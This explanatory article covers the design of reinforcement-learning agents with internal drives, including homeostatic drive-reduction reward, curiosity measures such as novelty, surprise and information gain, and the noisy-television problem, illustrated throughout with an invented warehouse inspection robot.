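# Designing artificial agents with competing internal drives

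## What competing internal drives are and where the idea comes from

An agent with competing internal drives is a program or robot that chooses what to do by weighing several measurements of its own condition, which may favour different actions. For example, a robot with a low battery may have to choose between going to the charger and exploring a new room. Because the agent has only one body, or one stream of output, its design must include a way to settle on a single choice at every step. Researchers have built such agents since at least the 1990s, mostly within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. They have tended to name the measurements after emotions and appetites, such as hunger, fear, curiosity and boredom.

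Engineers have a practical reason to borrow the idea of internal needs from biology. In *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) surveyed 52 papers and concluded that such needs give an agent a natural way to switch between goals. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a concern among critics that negative internal states could take priority over an agent's task and delay or interrupt it. They themselves think that narrow, purely computational tasks need no emotional component.

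An *internal signal* is a number that the agent computes about its own state or knowledge and uses to guide action or learning. An internal signal with a preferred level, such as battery charge, is a *need*. A *drive* is the pressure to act that an internal signal produces. Some agents have a separate *module* for each signal, which learns or scores actions for that signal only. *Arbitration* is the step that turns the modules' preferences into one action. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Moerland and colleagues, for instance, call the distance between a need's present level and its preferred level a "drive". *Deficit* is a better word for that distance, because the same deficit can produce a strong drive in one agent and almost none in another.

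### An inspection robot with four signals

An invented example is a simulated robot that patrols a warehouse, reads the temperature of each rack and reports to an operator. A charging dock stands at one end. The robot also has a learned model of what each rack's reading should be. At any moment it can recharge, enter a new aisle, repeat a puzzling measurement or keep scanning.

| Internal signal | What the number tracks | Action it favours |
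|---|---|---|
| Energy | Battery charge, which has a preferred level | Recharge |
| Curiosity | How much the robot could learn in places it has not scanned | Enter a new aisle |
| Boredom | How long recent readings have taught it nothing | Any change of activity, usually a new aisle |
| Confusion | How badly a reading clashes with the model | Repeat a puzzling measurement |

None of the four signals pushes the agent to keep scanning, which is its task. The reward for scanning comes from the operator, so the signals compete with the task as well as with one another.

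The robot runs in a loop: it senses, updates its internal signals, compares the available actions, acts and learns from the result. Suppose it measures a rack at 31 degrees when its model predicted 19, with the battery at 40 per cent. Confusion rises sharply, and boredom falls because something has happened. Energy is somewhat low and one aisle remains unvisited, but confusion outweighs both, so the robot measures the rack again. The second reading is 19. Confusion drops, the model now gives that sensor's readings slightly less weight, and the loop starts again with the battery at 39 per cent.

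### Reward, policy and action value

The "compare" and "learn" steps usually take the form of reinforcement learning. A *state* is the situation as the agent represents it. A *reward* is a number that scores the result of each action, and a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. An *action value* estimates the total future reward from taking a given action now. In an agent with several modules, each module keeps its own estimate. As Moerland and colleagues point out, the state must include the agent's internal variables. If it leaves out battery charge, for example, the agent cannot learn to scan at 90 per cent charge but not at 3 per cent.

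Future reward usually counts for less than immediate reward. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is the *discount factor*. In the invented warehouse, the robot earns 1 for each scan and has charge for two more. If it keeps scanning, it earns 1 now and 1 at the next step, then stops for good. If it recharges, it earns nothing for three steps and then 1 per step for ten steps. With γ at 0.9, scanning is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and recharging is worth about 4.75. With γ at 0.5, scanning is worth more, at 1.5 compared with about 0.25 for recharging.

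A far-sighted robot would therefore recharge just to keep scanning, even without an energy signal, provided it had already learned that a flat battery stops it from scanning. An energy signal can push the robot to recharge before it has ever run flat.

Agents seldom know their action values in advance and have to learn them from experience. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

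new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value available in the next state − old value)

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If the robot's estimate for "keep scanning" is 4, the reward is 1, the best value in the next state is 2 and γ is 0.9, the updated target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The estimate was too high by 1.2, so with α at 0.1 it falls by 0.12 to 3.88. Researchers call the quantity in brackets the temporal-difference error, and it concerns reward. *Prediction error* is the difference between what the agent's model predicted about the world and what the agent observed. The 31-degree rack produced a large prediction error whether or not any reward depended on it.

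In textbook presentations, the reward comes from outside the agent. An agent with internal drives computes some of its reward itself, and that part is generally called *intrinsic reward*. Moerland and colleagues, following earlier work by Singh and others, define the term more narrowly. They call a reward extrinsic if it depends on something particular in the world. A reward for eating is extrinsic because it depends on food, even when the agent's own sugar level affects the size of the reward. They reserve "intrinsic" for rewards that come from the agent's history and model, such as curiosity, which can arise in any state. By their definition, the robot's reward for restoring its charge is extrinsic, even though the robot computes it.

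### Drives, appraisals and modulators

In this literature the word "emotion" can refer to a drive, an appraisal or a modulator, and treating them as one thing causes much confusion. A drive favours particular actions, such as returning to the dock when the battery is low. An appraisal evaluates how an event bears on the agent's goals or knowledge, including how novel or relevant it is and how far the agent can control it. One of the simplest appraisals in Moerland and colleagues' survey scores relevance as 1 divided by (1 + the estimated distance to the goal), so a goal three steps away scores 0.25. The score affects behaviour only if a designer connects it to something, such as a reward or a learning rate. A modulator changes how the agent learns or decides without itself favouring an action. In the warehouse calculation, a modulator that lowered γ from 0.9 to 0.5 would reverse the choice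 between scanning and recharging once the action values had adjusted to the new value.

Moerland and colleagues classify the field differently, by where an emotion comes from, what form it takes and what it does. They find four origins: bodily needs, appraisals, the agent's own rewards and action values, and hard-wired links from the sensors. The form is either a named category, such as anger, or a position on a scale, such as pleasant to unpleasant. An emotion may alter the reward, become part of the state, adjust learning settings, influence the choice of action directly, or only inform an onlooker, without affecting behaviour. Drives correspond to the bodily needs in this scheme and modulators to the adjustment of learning settings, but only roughly, because one named emotion can fall into several of its categories.

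Researchers have used the word "fear" for many different mechanisms. Among the systems in Moerland's survey, Gadanho and Hallam's robot derives fear from collisions, and is less sensitive to them when it is hungry or restless. Salichs and Malfaz define fear of a state as the worst action value the agent has ever held there. Moerland's own earlier model computes fear by simulating ahead and checking for outcomes worse than expected. In the social robot Maggie, fear replaces the dominant need in the state, and the robot learns separate action values for frightened conditions. Shi and colleagues connect fear to the learning rate. Von Haugwitz and colleagues connect it to 1 − γ, so a more fearful agent would be more short-sighted. Williams and colleagues trained a network to adjust a robot's navigation settings, found that one of its nodes responded to pain and novelty and slowed the robot down,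 and only then named the node "fear". An assessor who reads that an agent "has fear" therefore learns almost nothing about how it will behave. A functional signal named "fear" also does not show that the agent feels anything, however closely its effects resemble those of fear in an animal.

Li and colleagues bring the classification closer to present-day machine learning. They define artificial emotion as the technical integration of emotion states into a system's internal representations and decisions. Such a state may act as a reinforcement signal, steer what a model generates, influence which goals take priority, or regulate memory or control. In their example of a reinforcement signal, which resembles the inspection robot, iCub humanoids with battery sensors move less, and more cautiously, as power runs down. In a planning system called NEMO, an "emotion selector" changes the order in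 which the agent carries out subtasks.

Their summary table marks homeostatic drives and intrinsic motivation as "Absent", meaning that no implementation exists. This may be fair for large recent systems, but it is wrong for artificial agents in general. Even a single laboratory's prototype should be enough for the label "Early", and Moerland and colleagues had already listed six papers that implemented a hunger drive, as well as several working measures of novelty and curiosity.

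### From rival instincts to interrupts

The idea that behaviour results from competition among motives is older than computing. Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, founders of ethology, the study of animal behaviour, explained instinctive acts by internal mechanisms that the right stimulus releases. Lorenz pictured motivation as a fluid that builds up pressure until it finds an outlet. Biologists have since abandoned this model because nervous systems carry information, not stored energy. The problem it addressed remains, because an animal cannot feed and flee at the same time. In psychology, Clark Hull argued in 1943 that reducing drives is a central cause of learning, and designers who reward an agent for meeting its needs still build on that idea.

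In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Herbert Simon (1967) treated competition between drives as a problem of program design. He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that human thinking serves many motives at once and begins in close association with feelings, whereas programs pursue a single goal without emotion. Simon treated the nervous system as a serial processor, able to do only a few things at a time, and asked how far such a processor could get without emotion. He thought it could get quite far, because goals can wait in a queue if together they need only a small share of the available time and each arises early enough. Hunger, for example, has to begin while the animal still has reserves to search for food. An activity ends when it has reached its goal, when it has done well enough, when its time is up ("impatience") or when its methods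 have all failed ("discouragement").

A queue fails when something cannot wait, so Simon added an interrupt system, and he identified its working with much of what people call emotion. The system needs a noticing process that runs more or less continuously alongside the current activity and can set it aside. Sudden events, nearly exhausted bodily reserves or an alarming association in memory can trigger an interrupt. Hunger and thirst grow with the hours of deprivation and take control when they pass a threshold of urgency. The choice of threshold matters for the inspection robot. If the trip from the farthest aisle to the dock uses 8 per cent of the charge, a threshold of 5 per cent would strand the robot there, and one of 60 per cent would keep sending it back to the dock too early. Simon also warned that an intense, persistent stimulus can keep interrupting the response it triggered until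 organised behaviour breaks down. His account was theoretical, and the programs he could cite had only rudimentary interrupts. One of them, a model of rote learning, broke off to attend to the next syllable.

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, likewise treat the conflict of motives as central. In their account, emotions are complex processes that arise when motives, beliefs and percepts interact. The fulfilment or violation of one motive, real or imagined, can disturb processes that other motives have started. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) group this work with Simon's and their own as "conflict theories". In 1999 Sloman wrote that intelligence does not require emotions, but that the mechanisms it does require sometimes produce them, a conclusion that many designers resisted. In his terms, a model that stores a degree of "fear" as a variable and attaches rules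 to it is shallow.

In *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002) of IBM Research replied that emotion should be a working component. They argued that an emotion mechanism coordinates the layers of a mind, and that without one the designer must anticipate every conflict between processes and specify a response to each. They also cited evidence that brain injuries that impair emotion also impair judgement, and that changing people's moods in experiments changes their memory and attention. This evidence counts against a clean separation of emotion from thought in humans, but it does not establish that a machine needs a dedicated emotion component. They had not demonstrated the abilities they hoped for in their own system, Joshua Blue. Alvarado and colleagues agree with Sloman that naming a variable "anger" does not make it emotional, and Sloman accepts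 that shallow models are worth building for limited purposes.

The inspection robot is shallow by Sloman's standard, since each of its four signals is a variable an engineer can log. His position still matters to anyone assessing such a machine. Suppose low energy sends the robot back to the dock each time it is about to repeat a puzzling measurement. Its confusion stays high, so it heads for the rack again, but the battery runs low before it arrives. An observer might well call that frustration, though the program has no variable with that name.

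## Defining needs that have a set point

Of the inspection robot's four signals, only energy has a preferred level, or *set point*, so it is the robot's only need. To model a battery as a need, a designer chooses a variable to measure, its set point, its decay rate and a function that converts the deficit into a drive.

The choice of variable, set point and decay rate affects what the robot does. Percentage charge is easy to read, but a worn battery at 50 per cent powers a shorter patrol than a new one, so remaining running time might be a better variable. A set point of 80 per cent may suit the robot better than 100, because lithium cells age faster when they stay full. The battery drains by itself, but the level of a need with no physical store, such as a need for company, falls only if the designer programs a decay rate.

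Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, give a complete set of these choices. They trained a simulated four-legged animal to walk, find food and balance two nutrients, red and blue. Each nutrient has a set point of 0 and falls by 0.00015 per 0.05-second step. A ball of food in the matching colour adds 0.1. The animal dies if either level leaves the range from −1 to 1, so it can die of overeating too. An animal that starts at its set points and never eats dies after about five and a half minutes. To hold both levels steady, it has to eat a ball about every 17 seconds, which leaves little time for anything else.

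The team tried three models of metabolism with the same reward, and the animals developed different eating habits under each. When the two nutrients were independent, the animals chose whichever food they lacked. If a surplus of one nutrient could offset a shortage of the other, they ate both foods only when short of both. An assessor should therefore examine the decay rule as closely as the reward.

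### Reward as a reduction in drive

Most work of this kind builds on a formula from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They wanted to explain where an animal's rewards come from, which ordinary reinforcement learning leaves to the designer. Their formula raises each deficit to the power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root:

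D = (deficit₁ⁿ + deficit₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = D before the action − D after it

Keramati and Gutkin call D the drive, a single number that combines the pressure from all the agent's needs. A deficit is a distance from the set point in either direction, so D rises when the agent has too much of something as well as when it has too little.

Suppose the inspection robot also has to keep its motor near 40 degrees. One unit of deficit is 10 percentage points of charge or 5 degrees of motor temperature. With the battery at 50 per cent and the motor at 45 degrees, the deficits are 3 and 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, D is the square root of 81 + 1, or about 9.06. Adding 10 points of charge cuts the larger deficit to 2 and D to the square root of 17, about 4.12, which earns a reward of about 4.93. Cooling the motor to 40 degrees removes the smaller deficit but only reduces D to 9, which earns about 0.06.

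The choice of units implicitly weights each need in the sum. If the designer had counted charge in steps of 5 points, the battery deficit would be 6, and its term would be 16 times as large.

### What the exponents do

The same two deficits give very different rewards under other exponents:

| Design | n | m | D | Reward for cutting the 3 to 2 | Reward for cutting the 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
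| Sum of deficits | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean (straight-line) distance | 2 | 2 | 3.16 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Squared distance | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Worked example | 4 | 2 | 9.06 | 4.93 | 0.06 |

In all four designs, cooling the motor would earn 1 if the battery were already at its set point. In the worked example the battery is low, and the root reduces this reward to 0.06. When m is above 1, a large deficit in one need shrinks the reward for meeting another. Keramati and Gutkin point to the same pattern in animals, where hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. When m is 1, the reward for meeting one need does not depend on the others.

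The ratio of n to m sets how much more a fixed amount of a resource is worth to a needier agent. When only the battery is off its set point, D is the deficit raised to the power n/m. In the worked example that power is 2, so reducing the deficit from 3 to 2 gives a reward of 5, while reducing it from 1 to 0 gives a reward of 1. If n equals m, both steps give the same reward.

Keramati and Gutkin recommend n > m > 1, which produces both effects and makes the agent risk-averse. At a deficit of 3, a certain gain of one unit earns a reward of 5, whereas an even chance of gaining two units or nothing earns 4 on average. The exponents are worth checking before implementing the formula, because the 2014 paper states that m = n = 1 gives Euclidean distance, which requires both to be 2. The review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, gives the correct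 values but uses m for the power instead of the root.

Not every later system follows the recommendation. The reward for the simulated animals that ate red and blue food was based on squared distance, so hunger for one nutrient did not reduce the reward for the other. Yoshida and colleagues also tried weighting the nutrients directly, at ratios from 1:1 to 16:1 in favour of blue. As the ratio rose, the animals let their red level stray further from its set point. The averages cover only animals that survived the test, so they do not show how many deaths a given weighting caused.

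### Why the agent has to discount

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its total discounted deviation from the set points, provided that it discounts the future. The proof rests on simple bookkeeping. Along any run, each value of D counts once as the "after" of one step and once as the "before" of the next. If the run never ends, or ends at the set point, the sum is:

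total discounted reward = D at the start − (1 − γ) × total discounted D afterwards

The agent cannot change its starting D, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping later values of D low. If γ is 1, the last term disappears, and every route between the same two conditions gives the same total reward, even one that nearly drains the battery.

For example, suppose the robot starts with D at 4. It could go straight to the dock and bring D to 0 in one step, or it could let D rise to 9, keep it there for a step and then recharge. Without discounting, both routes earn 4. With γ at 0.9, the direct route still earns 4, but the detour earns −5 + 0 + 0.81 × 9 = 2.29.

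An agent can sometimes do better by deliberately leaving a set point. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an animal that receives a cue and then a dose of ethanol, which lowers its body temperature. The agent learned to warm itself when the cue appeared, which reduced its total deviation from the set point. The inspection robot could likewise learn to charge past 80 per cent before an unusually long patrol.

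The two researchers also argue that such agents learn to avoid fatal extremes without visiting them. They started 100,000 simulated agents 30 units from the set point, and over 1,500 trials none strayed further than 61 units. But each action moved the level by only one unit and the agent could always step back, a protection that a robot lacks if its battery drains while it explores.

### Cues, advertisements and penalties

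Drive reduction shapes behaviour through learning. A simpler design computes a drive at every step and acts on the strongest. Khan and Cañamero (2022), in *The Long-Term Efficacy of “Social Buffering” in Artificial Social Agents*, used this method to study stress in a small simulated society. Their agents need energy and social contact, each with a set point of 1. Social contact falls by 0.003 per step, and energy falls faster the faster the agent moves. The program combines each deficit with a cue from the surroundings, such as food in view:

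motivation = deficit + deficit × cue

In the invented warehouse, a battery deficit of 0.4 would produce a motivation of 0.4 with no dock in view and 0.6 when a visible dock provides a cue of strength 0.5. A motivation of 0.6 would outrank a motor deficit of 0.5 with no cue. Because the cue multiplies the deficit, seeing a dock does not motivate a robot whose battery is already at its set point. The rule lets an agent take opportunities as they arise, needs no training and is easy to check by hand. But it uses only current deficits and cues, so it would not make the robot charge ahead of a long patrol.

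CLARION, a cognitive architecture that Ron Sun's group built to simulate human psychology, also takes both need and opportunity into account. Its drives range from food and water to recognition, dominance and fairness, and conditioning or outside instructions can create new ones. A layer of explicit goals sits above the drives and is more stable than they are. This stability helps an agent keep to a plan while its needs fluctuate, which suits a model of a person. The design is complex for a robot with one battery, however, and it is hard to say what would count as a measured deficit in fairness.

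In The Sims, a life-simulation game that Maxis released in 2000, each character has needs such as hunger, energy and fun, which decay over time. Each object carries an "advertisement", a list of the needs it can meet and by how much. The program scores these advertisements against the character's current needs and chooses among the best. Because the objects hold this information, designers can add a new one without changing the characters. But in a real warehouse, someone would have to write an entry for every dock and aisle and keep it accurate. If a dock broke and its entry wasn't updated, the robot would keep choosing it as if it still worked.

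*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) turns an agent's internal condition into a penalty. Four simulated agents search a walled grid for a radio beacon. Their motivational signal is 0.4 × the fraction of battery used + 0.4 × the fraction of mission time elapsed. At every step the program subtracts 0.6 times this signal from the reward. A higher signal also makes the agents choose actions less randomly. With 40 per cent of the battery left and half the time elapsed, the signal is 0.44 and the penalty about 0.26. On average over 40 simulations, agents with the signal learned to locate the beacon in fewer steps than agents without it, under all four learning methods tested.

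A small, bounded penalty is easy to add to an existing learner, and Shan and colleagues argue that it keeps learning stable. However, it is a weak model of a need. The agents can move or hover but cannot recharge, so no action brings the signal down. Their learned action values depend on position alone, so the agents cannot learn to prefer one route at high charge and another at low charge. A fixed penalty per step would also encourage the agents to finish early. The experiment compares agents only with and without the signal, so it does not show whether the battery and time readings add anything beyond such a penalty.

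### Needs that can be met and quantities without a ceiling

Once a need reaches its set point, the agent gains nothing by pursuing it further. A count of scanned racks has no set point, so at a reward of 1 per scan, the thousandth scan is worth as much as the first.

The difference affects even how a designer rewards charging. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for every 10 points of charge it gains and no penalty for charge it uses. It can then collect reward indefinitely by driving in circles and returning to the dock. With drive reduction and the exponents from the worked example, letting the battery deficit grow from 2 to 3 gives a reward of −5 and charging back gives +5, so the round trip totals zero, or slightly less with discounting.

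The robot also loses reward if it overcharges. Going from 70 to 100 per cent takes the battery from one unit below its set point to two units above, which raises D from 1 to 4 and gives a reward of −3. Some earlier models instead calculated reward by multiplying the size of an outcome by how deprived the agent was. Keramati and Gutkin show that this is a linear approximation of their own formula, and that it omits the penalty for overshooting, so a larger dose always gives more reward.

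A set point does little to prevent excess if another part of the reward outweighs it. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus for tasty food that did not depend on need, and their simulated agents settled above the set point. A bonus of 4 for every 10 percentage points of charge would have the same effect on the inspection robot. Charging from 80 to 90 per cent raises D by 1 and charging from 90 to 100 raises it by 3, so each step still earns a net reward.

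Faulty measurement can mislead the agent too. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal estimates the value of food from its taste before digesting it. They note that the link between reward and stability holds only if such estimates are unbiased. A robot that recorded a gain in charge whenever it touched its dock would keep earning reward even if the dock's cable were broken. Computing the reward from the measured battery level avoids this.

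A designer can turn the task itself into a need by setting a target, such as 20 racks an hour. The deficit should then count only shortfalls, because a symmetrical formula would penalise the agent for scanning a twenty-first rack. The target leaves time for charging and exploring, and removes the incentive to neglect both for one more scan. An operator hunting for an overheating rack wants as many scans as possible, so an unlimited reward suits that job better, as long as something else, such as a time limit or a protected battery reserve, limits the scanning. "How these agents go wrong" covers experiments on how well set points restrain runaway maximisation.

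### What the 2025 review counts as established

In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues treat it as proven that earning reward is equivalent to staying near the set points, given discounting. They say the theory also predicts risk aversion, competition between needs and preparation for expected disturbances, consistent with animal behaviour. They cite engineered systems that learn from camera images, control continuous movement and run on real robots. The review's claims about how widely the framework applies deserve more caution than the mathematics, because Gutkin helped create the framework and the review argues for it.

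The review is more tentative about needs beyond the body. It discusses proposals to treat money and social contact as quantities with set points, but describes hunger's effects on social and parenting behaviour as a challenge to the theory. It suggests that the framework can explain these interactions, but calls this speculation.

Biologists also have no way to observe the drive function in an animal, as Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) note in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. This matters less to an engineer, who can read the function in the agent's code. The paper's other reservation, that the model acts at regular time steps and consumes fixed doses, also applies to robots.

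Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) extended the framework to continuous time in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*. They objected that in the original version an inactive agent's internal state stays fixed, whereas a living body uses up its reserves even at rest. Their simulated agent learned to keep two resources near their set points while managing fatigue. They warned that learning may fail to converge with many more internal variables, which is one reason to consider a separate learner for each need.

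Exploration is also difficult. An agent that has found water must keep returning to it while searching for food, and the value of each discovery changes with the agent's condition. The 2025 review suggests that existing exploration methods would need to change to handle these shifting rewards. It also proposes adding intrinsic rewards for unfamiliar states and prediction errors, because an agent that has met all its needs otherwise has no reason to learn where the next supply might be.

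## Measuring curiosity, boredom and confusion

A robot can read its battery charge from a gauge, but it has to compute signals for curiosity, boredom and confusion from its own records of where it has been, what its model predicted, what it then observed and whether its predictions are improving. As with "fear", each term refers to several quite different calculations.

An early list of candidates came from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who in 1960 named four main properties that make a stimulus attract attention: novelty, uncertainty, conflict and complexity. *Computational Curiosity* (Wu, 2015) starts from his work. Berlyne also separated curiosity about a particular thing from a general search for stimulation, which mostly serves to relieve boredom. The inspection robot's separate curiosity and boredom signals roughly follow this division.

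### Four formulas for curiosity

Artificial agents commonly use one of four measures of curiosity. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for novelty, surprise and information gain. The version of learning progress below comes from *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2019).

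| Measure | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −log(share of past steps spent in this state) | The agent has seldom been here |
| Surprise | −log(estimated probability of this outcome, given the last state and action) | The model did not expect the outcome |
| Information gain | Distance between the model's probabilities before and after the observation | The observation changes the model |
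| Learning progress | Prediction error before an update − prediction error after it | The model is improving |

The logarithm turns a small probability into a large reward. An outcome with probability 1 scores 0, and one with probability 0.01 scores 4.6. Surprise is a form of prediction error for models that output probabilities. For a model that outputs a single value, such as a temperature, the squared difference between prediction and observation can serve instead. The distance in the information-gain formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more.

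Unlike novelty, surprise depends on the agent's last action. A robot that enters a rarely used aisle through the only door leading there gets a high novelty score and a surprise score near zero. Berlyne thought that novelty also depends on how recently the animal encountered the stimulus and how closely the stimulus resembles familiar ones, but the formula uses only the number of encounters.

Surprise and information gain look alike at first and then separate. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), estimate each probability from counts, where N is the number of states:

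estimated probability = (times the action led to this state + 1/N) / (times the agent tried the action + 1)

Suppose the warehouse has four locations. A ramp always takes the robot to bay A, while a faulty turntable sends it to bay A or bay B at random.

| | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| First try of either one | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| Ramp, after 100 tries | 0.007 | Under 0.000001 |
| Turntable, after 100 tries, half to each bay | 0.70 | 0.00005 |

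After 100 tries the robot has almost nothing left to learn about the turntable, so its information gain is close to zero. Its surprise will stay near 0.70 however many more times it rides, because the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If surprise is the robot's reward, the turntable gives about 100 times as much reward per ride as the ramp.

### The noisy-television problem

An agent that seeks out the unexpected can end up in front of a source of random, useless stimuli, such as static on a screen. Researchers call this trap the noisy-television problem. A second example illustrates it with prediction errors on a scale from 0 to 1. The inspection robot visits three aisles twice each. It already knows one aisle well, another has a regular temperature pattern that it has not yet learned, and the last has a broken sensor that returns random numbers.

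| Aisle | Error on first visit | Error on second visit | Learning progress | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Boredom |
| Learnable | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Curiosity |
| Random sensor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Confusion |

A robot that follows raw prediction error goes back to the broken sensor, where the error is now 0.9, compared with 0.5 in the learnable aisle. The gap will widen because every useful visit to the learnable aisle reduces the error there. A robot that follows learning progress returns to the learnable aisle, the only one where its model has improved.

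The familiar aisle and the broken sensor both score 0 for progress, so the designer also needs the level of error to distinguish them. If the designer counts error above 0.3 as high and progress above 0.1 as real, low error without progress means boredom, high error without progress means confusion, and high error with progress means curiosity. The robot can then leave the familiar aisle, where it has nothing more to learn, and report the broken sensor.

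Two visits are too few to measure progress reliably. Suppose the broken sensor produces errors of 0.9, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.7. The first two suggest progress of 0.3, but the average error rises from 0.75 in the first pair to 0.85 in the second, so the model has not improved. Averaging over more visits makes the signal more reliable but slower. A longer average still cannot distinguish a random aisle from a regular one that is too difficult for the robot's model to learn.

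### From Schmidhuber to current methods

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1990 design rewarded a controller in proportion to the prediction errors of its world model, the part of the program that forecasts what the controller will sense next. A year later, he rewarded the expected reduction in those errors instead. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent that tries to bring about situations where it expects, from experience, to learn something. The agent consists of four networks and uses Q-learning to maximise the expected rise in the reliability of its predictions. In an artificial environment with random outcomes, Schmidhuber found that it could do better than earlier systems, which trained their world models by methods such as random search.

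Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later classified such rewards. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, a *homeostatic* motivation, such as the need for energy, can be satisfied and returns the agent to an equilibrium. A *heterostatic* motivation, such as curiosity, keeps pushing the agent out of its usual states, which is why a curiosity signal has no obvious set point.

Prediction error came back into use with deep learning. Pathak and colleagues used it as a reward in 2017, and Burda and colleagues studied this kind of curiosity on a large scale in 2018. In their version of the noisy television, the agent could change the channel and so produce new, unpredictable pictures. Researchers label this work inconsistently. Yu and colleagues cite the 2017 paper as an example of learning progress, while Modirshanechi and colleagues class it as surprise. Surprise is the better label, because the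 reward was the error itself and not its decline.

Several later methods try to keep agents curious without attracting them to noise. Some measure how much several models disagree about what will happen next, since models with enough experience of a random source should all predict the same spread of outcomes. Others reward progress again, and a 2022 method from Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimates how much of the uncertainty is irreducible randomness. Modirshanechi and colleagues group disagreement and progress with information gain, because all three fade as the agent gains experience. Machine learning researchers have not settled on this group, however, and in 2025 Modirshanechi and colleagues still treated novelty, surprise and information gain as three separate families of intrinsic reward.

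### Six intrinsic rewards compared

Which family works best depends on the environment and the purpose of exploring. Gruaz and colleagues found this by testing six intrinsic rewards in the same set of simulated worlds. Each world had 100 states, arranged as rooms joined by corridors. A room was either neutral or one of three special types. A *sink* was easy to enter and hard to leave. A *source* had extra exits to distant places. In a *stochastic* room, actions led to a random neighbouring state. The agents began with no map, built a model as they explored and used it to plan.

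Three of the rewards were novelty, surprise and information gain. *Empowerment* rewards states that offer many options with predictable results. The *maximum occupancy principle* rewards unlikely transitions together with varied actions. *Successor-predecessor intrinsic exploration*, or SPIE, rewards rare states and those that are hard to reach except through a bottleneck. The team let each agent run for 10,000 steps in worlds that contained one room of every type:

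| Intrinsic reward | Where the agent spent its time |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Spread almost evenly, and quickly |
| Surprise | Largely in the stochastic room, once it had learned enough |
| Information gain | Everywhere at first, then close to random wandering |
| Empowerment | Mainly in places it already knew, usually the sink |
| Maximum occupancy | Much like surprise, with more random wandering |
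| SPIE | Much like novelty, but slower to even out |

The surprise-seeking agents confirm the noisy-television problem in a controlled setting. Information gain avoids it, but an agent that has learned everything receives no reward and so has no reason to prefer one action to another. For a patrol robot, this is harmless as long as another signal or the task takes over. The empowerment-seeking agents performed badly because unexplored regions looked to them like places where they had no control, so they stayed away. When the researchers gave the same agents a correct map, they moved to the source room with its many exits. Other researchers had intended empowerment as a way to seek control, usually with the map known in advance, so its failure here is little evidence of how well it works for that purpose.

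Gruaz and colleagues measured exploration by how quickly the agent found every state, how accurate its model became, and how evenly it kept visiting states. Across 135 variants of the worlds, seeking information gain worked best on average for discovery and accuracy, and seeking novelty worked best for even visiting. The order reversed in some worlds. Novelty seekers discovered states faster when many actions led back to a sink, because information seekers tried every action and so kept returning to it. But novelty seekers did poorly when the paths branched heavily, since they sometimes went after a new state and left other actions untried.

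A simple mixture did well nearly everywhere:

reward = α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty

With α at 0.5 or 0.75, the mixed agents came close to the best single-reward agents on all three scores, and occasionally beat them. With α at 0.75, they also came close to the best at finding a hidden external reward, whether it was there from the start, appeared later with an announcement, or appeared later without one. In the warehouse, these three cases would correspond to searching for an overheating rack that is already there, driving to one the operator has just reported, and coming across one nobody has noticed.

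These results come from small worlds with a countable list of states, and from agents with perfect memory and efficient planning. The researchers also tuned the randomness of each agent's choices separately for every combination of reward, world type and score, so a designer who has to pick one setting in advance should expect weaker results. Combining the two measures, as they recommend, is still the best-supported starting point among these comparisons. "Rules for choosing one action" covers how much weight to give the combined measure relative to a low battery.

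While a randomly moving agent was still learning, its surprise and information gain rose and fell together, with a correlation of at least 0.87. An assessor who looks only at early logs could therefore mistake one for the other. Once the agent has learned its surroundings, surprise stays high near random events but information gain does not.

### Noise attracts people too

Researchers had long believed that people are not prone to the noisy-television problem, which made human curiosity look like a good model to copy. Modirshanechi and colleagues tested this with a maze-like task. Participants saw an image and clicked one of three disks below it to move to another image. Six images led in order to a goal. At the fourth, one disk led into a set of 50 images. Within that set, two of the three disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the third led back out. None of the 50 contained a reward.

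The participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had made two of them practically unreachable. Each person therefore found the same goal every time, and its value depended on the group. People whose goal paid 2 francs had good reason to keep looking, and their searches did not get shorter over the last four rounds. Some of the people who had already found the 4-franc goal still went back to the random images, even though they had nothing to gain.

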